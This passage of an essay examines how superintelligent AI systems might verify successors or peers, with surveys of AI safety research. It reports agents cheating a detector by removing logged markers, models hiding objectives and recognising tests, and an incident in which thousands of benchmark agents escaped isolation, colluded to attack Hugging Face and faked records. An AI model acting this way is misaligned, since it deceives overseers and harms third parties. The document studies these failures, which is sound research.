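which is highest when x is 100. The agent would give the upstream city everything, and the downstream program would have done better to fight. The two could solve this by choosing the weights by lottery, with a 60 per cent chance that the agent serves only the upstream city and a 40 per cent chance that it serves only the other. Their expected scores are then 60 and 40, which still beat 48 and 32. But the draw has to come after the handover, because a loser that still had its resources might fight anyway.

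### When the two minds disagree about the facts

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports the fixed weighted sum when both parties start with the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to. In that case, any policy that can't be improved for one party without making the other worse off maximises such a sum. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that this fails if the parties' initial beliefs differ. The weights should then shift over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the agent observes.

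For example, suppose the upstream program thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a wet winter and its neighbour thinks 40 per cent. The agent multiplies each weight by the probability that party gave to what happened. After a wet winter, the weights are in the ratio

0.6 × 0.8 : 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.48 : 0.16,

which is 75 to 25. After a dry winter the ratio is 0.12 to 0.24, or about 33 to 67. Each party expects to gain from this rule. By its own forecast, the upstream program expects an average weight of 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 33, or about 67 instead of 60. Its neighbour expects 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 67, or about 50 instead of 40. In effect, they are betting influence over the river on the weather.

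Dai had suggested averaging the two sets of beliefs as well as the utility functions. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, found that the agent should instead use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. A party with poor forecasts may then lose nearly all its influence. After several wet winters, the downstream program would rewrite the agent if it could, so it would no longer trust the agent in the sense defined at the start.

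### What could go wrong with the merger

Each side could hide some of its resources. Suppose the upstream program has 60 units and the downstream program has 40, but the downstream program hands over only 30 and hides 10. The new agent has 90, so the downstream program couldn't use its hidden reserve to retake the river by force. But it would still get its full share of the agent's work and could use the reserve as it liked. The agreement could require the agent to reduce the weight it gives any party it catches cheating. This would deter only a party that expected the agent to find the reserve, so the problem of hidden computers remains.

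The handover is also risky if one side goes first. The two could instead transfer their resources in a hundred equal steps and design the agent to side with whichever party kept going if the other stopped. If the downstream program stopped halfway, it would have 20 units left against its neighbour's 30 and the agent's 50. But some assets are hard to divide. A dam may have a single control room, and whoever hands that over gives up the whole dam at once.

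The two sides would probably also dispute the weights. In the table above, any upstream weight between 0.3 and about 0.79 leads to a plan that both programs prefer to fighting. The agent gives the upstream city priority if the weight is above 0.5 and treats the cities equally if it is below, which changes each side's score by 15 points. If the weights reflect each side's chance of winning a war, both also have a reason to build weapons before they negotiate.

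A party could also lie about its utility function. If the downstream program claimed that the second plan was worth 10 to it instead of 55, the weighted sum for that plan would fall from 73 to 55. The agent would then choose equal priority, which is really worth 70 to the downstream program. Checking the new agent's code wouldn't expose the lie, because the agent would be correctly maximising the function it was given. To detect the lie, the upstream program would need to know the downstream program's real goals, which merging was supposed to make unnecessary.

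The most serious objection to merging is that the new agent is a successor to both minds. Each mind has to establish that the new agent will pursue the agreed sum in situations neither mind can foresee, and it faces all the difficulties a single mind has in verifying its own successor. Merging therefore replaces the problem of verifying what code a peer runs with the problem of whether the two can build a trustworthy mind.

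That may still be a good exchange, because the two can choose a design that is easy to check, whereas neither can choose how the other's existing mind was designed. Since they distrust each other's tools, each can compile the design with its own compiler and use Wheeler's method to compare the results. A backdoor would then survive only if both compilers inserted it. This works less well for hardware, but each side could at least watch the chips being made.

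The two could make the job easier by building something much simpler than themselves. If an agent only divides the water according to a fixed table, its code could be short enough for both to prove that it does so, and neither would have to reveal or merge its other goals. But an agent that simple can't handle a drought that the table doesn't cover, or recognise a scheme to get around its rules. If its makers still exist and have resources of their own, it would have to enforce an agreement between two minds far more intelligent than it is. They could make it more intelligent, but that would also make it harder to check.

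## What tests of present AI systems show

Present AI systems fall far short of superintelligence, so tests of them can't settle whether one superintelligence could verify another, but they can show how particular ways of checking a mind succeed or fail in practice. This already matters because AI companies use their current models to build and judge the next ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends on those models' judgment of Claude's work.

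The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Models can take over some of this review work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a system must reproduce the results of a published paper from the underlying data. AI systems managed this about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later.

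### Benchmarks in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs with tests. Their system improves a coding agent, a program that gives a language model tools for running commands and editing files. The agent can rewrite this program but not the language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the rewriting. Each round has four steps:

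1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. It writes the improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

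After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks the researchers used from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, while the original solved 20 per cent. The score on another benchmark, Polyglot, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included better editing tools and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best one. The improved agent also did better when both agents used a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks compared with 19 per cent for the original.

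The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both. Keeping a worse version does little harm when it runs in an isolated test environment, but the old water program couldn't put a worse controller in charge of the river to see what its descendants would be like.

This design avoids the Löbian obstacle because no agent has to approve its successor. A fixed outer program runs the tests and manages the archive, and the agents can't edit it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit their own self-modification procedure. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor to this design, guides its search with a score for an agent's clade, meaning the agent and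 all its descendants. That score is closer to what a mind choosing a successor needs to know, because an agent that solves tasks well may still produce poor successors.

Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful behaviour. They ran every agent in isolation with a time limit and kept a record of each change. But they warned that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment. The language model stayed the same throughout each run, so their experiment gives little evidence about whether goals survive a deeper rewrite.

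A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how a successor can pass a test without having the quality the test is meant to measure. Claude sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault and scored each agent from 0 to 2. Their detector looked for imitated tool calls by checking the model's own text for special markers that the program logged whenever the model used a tool.

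One agent scored 1.67 by detecting imaginary calls and removing them. Another got a perfect 2 after only two modifications because it had stopped logging the markers the detector relied on, although it had been instructed not to change them. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code wasn't hidden. A mind that picked its successor by score alone would have chosen the second agent.

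### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers can also train a new model on text that an existing one has written. In 2025 Alex Cloud and co-authors showed that the new model can pick up the existing model's bad traits even when developers read the text and remove anything objectionable. They called this effect subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it that it is obsessed with cats. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trained on the teacher's numbers sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too, even though the numbers contain no reference to cats.

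In one of Cloud's experiments, the teacher's favourite animal was the owl. The student named the owl as its favourite about 12 per cent of the time before training and over 60 per cent afterwards. In another, the teacher was a misaligned model, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary questions, compared with under 1 per cent for students of a normal teacher.

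The effect generally fails when the teacher and student come from different base models, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where J describes how sensitive the outputs are to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by

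δ = ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ · δ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. Cloud and co-authors proved a theorem of this kind. The argument fails if the models start from different parameters, because the same change Δ can affect the student quite differently. It also doesn't show how far the student will move or which traits it will pick up.

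It isn't clear how widely subliminal learning occurs. Cloud's group found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Others found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adding a small set of new parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so, the effect might not appear when developers train all of a model's parameters. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper focuses on open models, and its explanation may not apply to the GPT models.

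If the old water program used its own records to train a successor built on the same base network, the successor might pick up goals that the old program had never managed to write down. It might also pick up faults that nobody had noticed, and removing suspicious records wouldn't reliably prevent this. The downstream program, which another maker built on a different network, would be much less likely to pick up either from the same records.

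### Searching for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic tested inspection more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers had taught the model about these biases through invented documents and trained it not to reveal its objective when asked.

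The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed. A mind that trains its own successor has the same kind of access as the successful teams, but a peer might allow only questions.

Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. The task was also easier than a real audit, because the teams knew there was something to find and the training data contained documents about the biases. If a model developed an unwanted goal by accident, its training data might not mention that goal. Still, the experiment shows that people can sometimes find an objective in a neural network, even though they can't read the network like an ordinary program.

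### Models that correct other models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could fix alignment faults. They chose ten ordinary faults that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and compared results.

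For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

c = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 gives c = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. Shares of 0.75, 0.75 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method scored 0 if it left any benchmark unimproved. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

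For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods developed on only one benchmark did not generalise, which suggests the variety of tests mattered.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' winning scores was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck.

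Another experiment came closer to one model shaping its successor. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model's alignment scores on the ten faults were close to those of the version Anthropic released. The tests covered only those faults, so the scores don't show that the two versions were equally well aligned overall.

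A monitor detected agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The monitor that approved each method's code was itself Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots.

In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to rate their own summaries above others that people judged equally good. The bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. Newer models may behave differently, but a company that uses one model as both researcher and reviewer should check for this bias.

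Chen's agents learned from benchmarks whether they had succeeded, but many safety questions have no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when one generation of AI helps to align the next, the research may contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Everyone could then be confident in a misaligned successor, even if no model had sabotaged the work. Chen's results don't refute this argument, because the researchers deliberately chose faults that are easy to measure.

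### When a model recognises a test

Behavioural tests are weaker evidence if a model can tell that it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about rules against covert action before acting. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

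However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers altered this reasoning and found that the models acted covertly less often when they were aware of a test and more often when they were not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes the situation is real.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the old water program thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its successor has the wrong goals. A successor with the wrong goals would misbehave in 5 per cent of situations, and a faithful one never would. If the successor passes 100 independent tests, the probability that it has the wrong goals falls to

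(0.1 × 0.95¹⁰⁰)/(0.1 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 0.0007,

or less than one in a thousand.

Now suppose a successor with the wrong goals would recognise nine tests in ten and behave well in those, so that it would misbehave in only 0.5 per cent of all tests. Replacing 0.95 with 0.995 in the formula gives a probability of about 6 per cent, roughly ninety times higher. If the successor would recognise every test, the probability stays at 10 per cent however many tests it passes.

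The program could learn more by reading the successor's reasoning. Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a monitor can search this text for signs of misconduct. Suppose the successor would recognise every test, but the monitor had an 80 per cent chance of exposing wrong goals and never raised a false alarm. If the monitor found nothing, the probability of wrong goals would fall from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent (0.02/0.92). With only a 30 per cent chance of exposing them, it would fall to about 7 per cent.

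Monitoring a model's chain of thought has become less informative for at least one leading model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post, quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

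OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, so it shows more about Astra's abilities than its tendencies. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

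OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. This may be a real improvement, but a model that was better at recognising tests could produce the same result. Reading the model's reasoning is one way to tell which explanation is right, but this has become harder.

Some of the loss of readable reasoning could come from design choices. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that the safety experts it quotes mainly feared the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on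 an industry standard for monitorability. A standard could help because a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may otherwise lose business to one that doesn't.

### The July 2026 agent incident

Some evidence about how AI systems treat each other comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks each agent to break into a practice target using a given software flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

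These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

The attack seems to have grown out of an attempt to cheat. By its creators' estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's targets can't be broken into in the specified way. Agents assigned such targets worked out the right answers another way, but they believed an automated scorer would check their method. They spent most of their effort trying to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

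METR looked at the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could give several reasons.

The agents cooperated without proofs about each other's code. Some ran experiments that could ruin their chances on their own task, so others could learn from the result. When one hesitated, another pressed it to keep its promise because the information might "save hundreds". METR didn't notice agents benefiting from the group's work without contributing to it.

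The attack is weak evidence about peers with different goals. Around 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and a shared interest in fooling the scorer. OpenAI had also trained them to collaborate in some settings, which may explain part of their behaviour. But the attack shows that copies of a model can quickly organise against the wishes of the people running them.

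The agents also had trouble telling who had sent a message, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, at least 19 had published keys and they had sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but nothing tied the key to a particular agent. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

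Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. The agents could see each other's misconduct, but METR found none that alerted a person or reported it outside the group, though between three and six considered doing so. Some didn't think it was their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

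The incident was unusually large, but METR had documented dozens more like it across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to record such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, including how the models' motives arose.

Investigating AI models is difficult when they can alter the evidence. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained actions the agents had faked. All the fakes it found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to detect.

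There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The copies made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and the copy that summarised this didn't make clear that it was deceptive. A second copy suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved it. METR found no clear case of a copy lying in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

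## How small failures add up over many minds and generations

If the old water program hands over to a successor, that successor will eventually face the same decision, and so will the one after it. A mind with the wrong goals will probably build successors that share them, so one failure can spoil every later generation. Let e be the probability that any one handover fails. If each handover is a fresh, independent risk, n of them all succeed with probability

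(1 − e)ⁿ.

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent would be very good for a single handover. Over 1,000 handovers, the probability that all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance that a million handovers all succeed, the failure rate has to be about one in a hundred million.

| Failure chance per handover | 10 handovers | 1,000 handovers | 1,000,000 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
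| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99% |

The risks may not be independent, though. Suppose each of 1,000 generations uses the same method to check its successor, and the only danger is a 0.1 per cent chance that the method is unsound. If the method is sound, every handover succeeds, so the chance that all 1,000 succeed is still 99.9 per cent. A mind would therefore do better to settle a hard question once, such as whether its axioms are true, than to make a new judgement in every generation.

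Testing can't show that a failure rate is as low as one in a hundred million. A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, so establishing a rate that low would take some 300 million trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't measure the reliability of life-critical software, even when several separately written programs do the same job.

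### Checking by vote

A mind can lower its failure rate by having several copies judge a successor and following the majority. Suppose three copies vote and each errs independently with probability 0.1 per cent. The majority errs if two or three of them do, which has probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 3e²,

or about three in a million. A run of 1,000 handovers then succeeds with probability 99.7 per cent instead of 37. With five copies the majority errs about once in a hundred million votes, which is low enough for the million handovers.

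But if all the copies share a flaw, they will all make the same mistake. Suppose each copy errs in 0.1 per cent of cases, and a tenth of those errors come from a shared flaw. The majority then errs in at least 0.01 per cent of votes, however many copies there are. A run of 1,000 handovers succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, and a run of a million almost certainly fails. Exact copies of a program that makes no random choices always agree when given the same evidence, so voting protects them only against hardware faults.

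Writing the programs separately helps less than one might expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They ran the programs on a million random cases, and 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

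About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson caution that they studied a single, fairly small problem, and they conclude only that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts.

Language models share errors too. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much an average varies when the answers in it are correlated. It implies that N answers with an average correlation of ρ are worth only

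N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. Thirty estimates were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.69.

A vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. At least one model correctly answered 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated among models that are individually accurate or come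 from the same developer. If this continues, checkers may become less independent as they become more capable.

Disagreement between checkers can also serve as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red whenever the two disagreed. A water program could postpone a handover unless all three checkers approved it. Postponing a handover is usually much safer than failing to adjust a sluice in a flood. If the checkers' errors were independent, all three would wrongly approve a successor about once in a billion times. But a flaw they all shared would produce no disagreement, so it wouldn't trigger the alarm.

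### Keeping the original

The calculations so far assume that each generation judges the next by its own goals. A mind could instead store its original goals and check every successor against them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that this could keep an institution's values stable for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

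Storing the values exactly is the easiest part. Computers use discrete numbers, so they can keep several copies of a file and restore any damaged digit from the others. The chance that random damage affects most of the copies falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Long calculations can be protected in a similar way if several machines perform each part and pass on the most common result. A calculation with w steps then needs a number of operations proportional to w log w, which is manageable even when w is enormous. These estimates assume that faults are independent, which is fair for small hardware faults but not for a meteor that destroys a whole computer, so the institution would keep copies in many places.

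An institution could store whole minds as well as text. It could restart a stored AI, or perhaps an emulation of a human brain, and ask what it thinks of a new technology, which nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible. It could also reset its working minds to an earlier state, and use copies that have learned less to supervise those that have learned more.

Resetting to a stored original prevents failures from accumulating. Suppose an institution makes 1,000 successors in turn, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong. If it makes each one from the original, the last has a 99.9 per cent chance of being faithful, compared with about 37 per cent if each is made from the one before. On average, one of the thousand will still go wrong, and it could do lasting damage if it corrupted the original or prevented the next reset.

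Forethought's argument depends on two demanding conditions: somebody must first be able to build AI with the intended goals, and the institution must have uncontested military and economic power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such power would make alignment easier, because the institution could ban competing systems and use slow, expensive methods to study its own. They don't claim that anyone will build such an institution, or that it would necessarily be good. They consider the claims about exact storage and protection from disruption solid, but are less sure that the AI systems would keep their goals, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

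The institution the paper describes could manage with AI of roughly human ability and never improve it. Its testers would then be as capable as the minds they tested, and could notice any clue that might reveal a test to those minds. A mind that wants a more capable successor doesn't have this advantage. The paper suggests making each new system only slightly stronger than its testers and using many testers at once. But each small improvement is another handover with its own risk, and the testers may well share blind spots.

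### Applying old values to new discoveries

Error correction can ensure that a computer stores a goal exactly and runs its programs correctly, but a mind that reasons correctly can still apply the goal differently after learning something new.

Suppose the old water program leaves its successors the instruction "keep the river clean", at a time when "clean" means free of bacteria and silt. A thousand generations later, the wording is unchanged, but chemists discover that a natural mineral in the water slightly harms people who drink it and that the river's fish can't live without it. The instruction doesn't settle whether removing the mineral would make the river cleaner. Forethought relates this kind of problem to what Peter de Blanc in 2011 called an ontological crisis, in which an agent's new picture of the world no longer fits the concepts that define its goals.

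The institution could restart the original program and ask what it meant. But the original doesn't know about the mineral, so somebody has to explain the discovery, and the program's answer may depend on whether the explanation begins with the people or the fish. Forethought treats this kind of dependence as a possible sign of drift. As a remedy, it proposes restarting many copies, giving them the facts in different orders and letting them discuss the question.

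If 70 out of 100 copies favoured removing the mineral, the institution would have a decision, but it still wouldn't know whether the instruction required it. Voting helps when there is a right answer and each voter sometimes misses it by chance, but here the original goal may not contain an answer.

A very cautious institution could avoid such questions by choosing an option that was certainly not catastrophic, then stopping its minds from investigating further. It could also halt progress in philosophy, or even in technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an incoherent set of values might survive indefinitely this way, because nobody would discover the incoherence. But if the institution stopped too early, it would have given up building better successors, and it might lack the technology to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

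### Minds too far away to ask

Referring hard questions to a central authority works only if the answer arrives in time. Sending a question to the nearest star beyond the Sun and getting an answer back would take over eight years, and doing so across the galaxy would take about 200,000. A distant mind has to decide most things for itself, so whoever sends it must be satisfied with its goals before it leaves.

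There may be plenty of time to check. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, compares a ship that leaves immediately at speed v₁ with one that leaves d years later at a higher speed v₂. Over a distance L, the later ship arrives first if

L/v₁ > d + L/v₂.

On a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, going faster by about a billionth of the speed of light makes up for leaving a year later. A civilisation whose ships were still improving could therefore spend years examining the minds it planned to send. The delay would be a greater disadvantage in a race with a rival if both already had the fastest possible ships.

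The risk also depends on how far each ship travels before it builds the next. Suppose a line of settlements crosses 100,000 light-years and each handover has a 0.1 per cent chance of failure. Journeys of 10 light-years require 10,000 handovers, and the chance that all succeed is about 1 in 22,000. Journeys of 10,000 light-years require only ten, and the chance is 99 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation spanning several stars could fairly easily launch probes towards the whole reachable universe, which would keep the number of generations small. Each settlement would still have to rely on its own later selves and successors.

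Forethought suggests that separated settlements could carry a stored procedure for resolving any differences if they met again. This would work for disagreements its designers foresaw. But if one settlement had removed a mineral from its rivers and another had protected its fish, each might conclude that the other had drifted, even though both had applied the same text sensibly.

### When expansion favours lineages that drift

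Drift would matter less if it pushed different settlements in random directions, but competition may favour some changes over others. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models a wave of settlement spreading from star to star. He assumes that colonies act for themselves, that their values vary or can change, and that nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled places. In his model, if settlement continues for long enough, the colonists at the frontier will be those that keep up the highest sustainable speed, whatever their ancestors wanted, because colonies that stop to use their resources for something else fall behind.

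How much this matters depends on the number of generations. Suppose each faithful settlement founds 2 new ones per generation, while each settlement that has drifted towards expansion founds 2.2. The ratio of drifted to faithful settlements then grows by 10 per cent per generation. If it starts at one to a million, it is still below three to a million after ten generations, but after 145 there are as many drifted settlements as faithful ones. Sandberg makes the same contrast between Hanson's model, which has short journeys and many generations, and long-range launches, which leave less time for selection.

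A faithful lineage could also expand as fast as its rivals and pursue its other goals after the race was over. Instructions for what to do then would take up very little of a probe's memory and hardly slow it down. But they would do nothing useful during the expansion, so competition wouldn't weed out lineages that lost them. They would last only if each generation copied them exactly and interpreted them the same way.

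Selection would have much less effect if copying were exact, because evolution needs inherited differences. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, suggests that errors building up in self-replicating probes could explain why none have reached us. Good error correction would make such a buildup unlikely in the probes' software, but might not prevent faults in what they build or changes in what they learn. Settlers could also agree to limit competition. Hanson (2008) accepts that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

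### When one failure is enough

Having many settlements helps if the aim is for at least one faithful mind to survive. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that this doesn't require very many copies. A single copy with a fixed chance of loss in each period is certain to disappear eventually. But if losses are independent and the number of copies grows with the logarithm of time, there is a chance that some will survive forever.

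For example, suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of loss per period, the survivors replace any lost copies, and there are at least 2 log₁₀ t copies in period t. That means six copies in period 1,000 and twelve in period 1,000,000. The chance of losing all of them in period t is then at most 1/t², so from the second period onwards the chance of surviving forever is at least

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²)(1 − 1/4²)… = 1/2.

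Adding settlements increases the total risk if any one of them can destroy all the others. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) argues that a galaxy-wide disaster becomes almost inevitable when many independent actors each have a small chance of causing one, unless something governs them all very effectively. Suppose there are a billion settlements, and each has a one in a trillion chance of causing such a disaster in any century. The total risk is then 0.1 per cent per century, and the chance of a disaster within 1,000 centuries is about 63 per cent.

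A reader commenting on the post objects that most such disasters either could be defended against, as with self-replicating machines, or depend on doubtful assumptions about physics. Sandberg also assumes that settlements can keep what they have claimed. Defenders can destroy their own resources if invaded, so the invader would use up resources on the attack and gain none. A drifted settlement would then hold only its own star and whatever unclaimed ones it reached first. However, Sandberg notes that this deters only invaders that want resources. It would not deter a settlement that had drifted towards wanting its neighbours dead.

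## Whether many superintelligences need a central monitor

If nobody can be sure that every settlement has kept its goals, one answer is to give a single ruler the power to stop any that turn dangerous. The upstream water program also wouldn't have to verify its neighbour's goals or code if a ruler stronger than both would punish either one for breaking their agreement. But both programs would then depend on the ruler, which is another mind whose actions they can't predict.

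Writers disagree about whether a world of many superintelligences needs a central monitor. They have proposed four main arrangements, each of which requires someone to verify something.

| Arrangement | What someone must verify | Who must do it | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | The ruler's goals, and those of each successor | Its makers, then the ruler itself | If the ruler fails, nobody can correct it |
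| Many systems that check each other | Each system's actions and strength | All the others | The others can stop the faulty system if they are strong enough and act together |
| Narrow systems that compete, with people in charge | Plans and answers | Rival systems, then people | A rival can expose the fault, unless it colludes |
| Minds that verify each other or merge | The code each mind runs, or the merged mind's design | Each mind for itself | A cheated mind loses what it staked, and a faulty merged mind rules everyone |

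### One ruler

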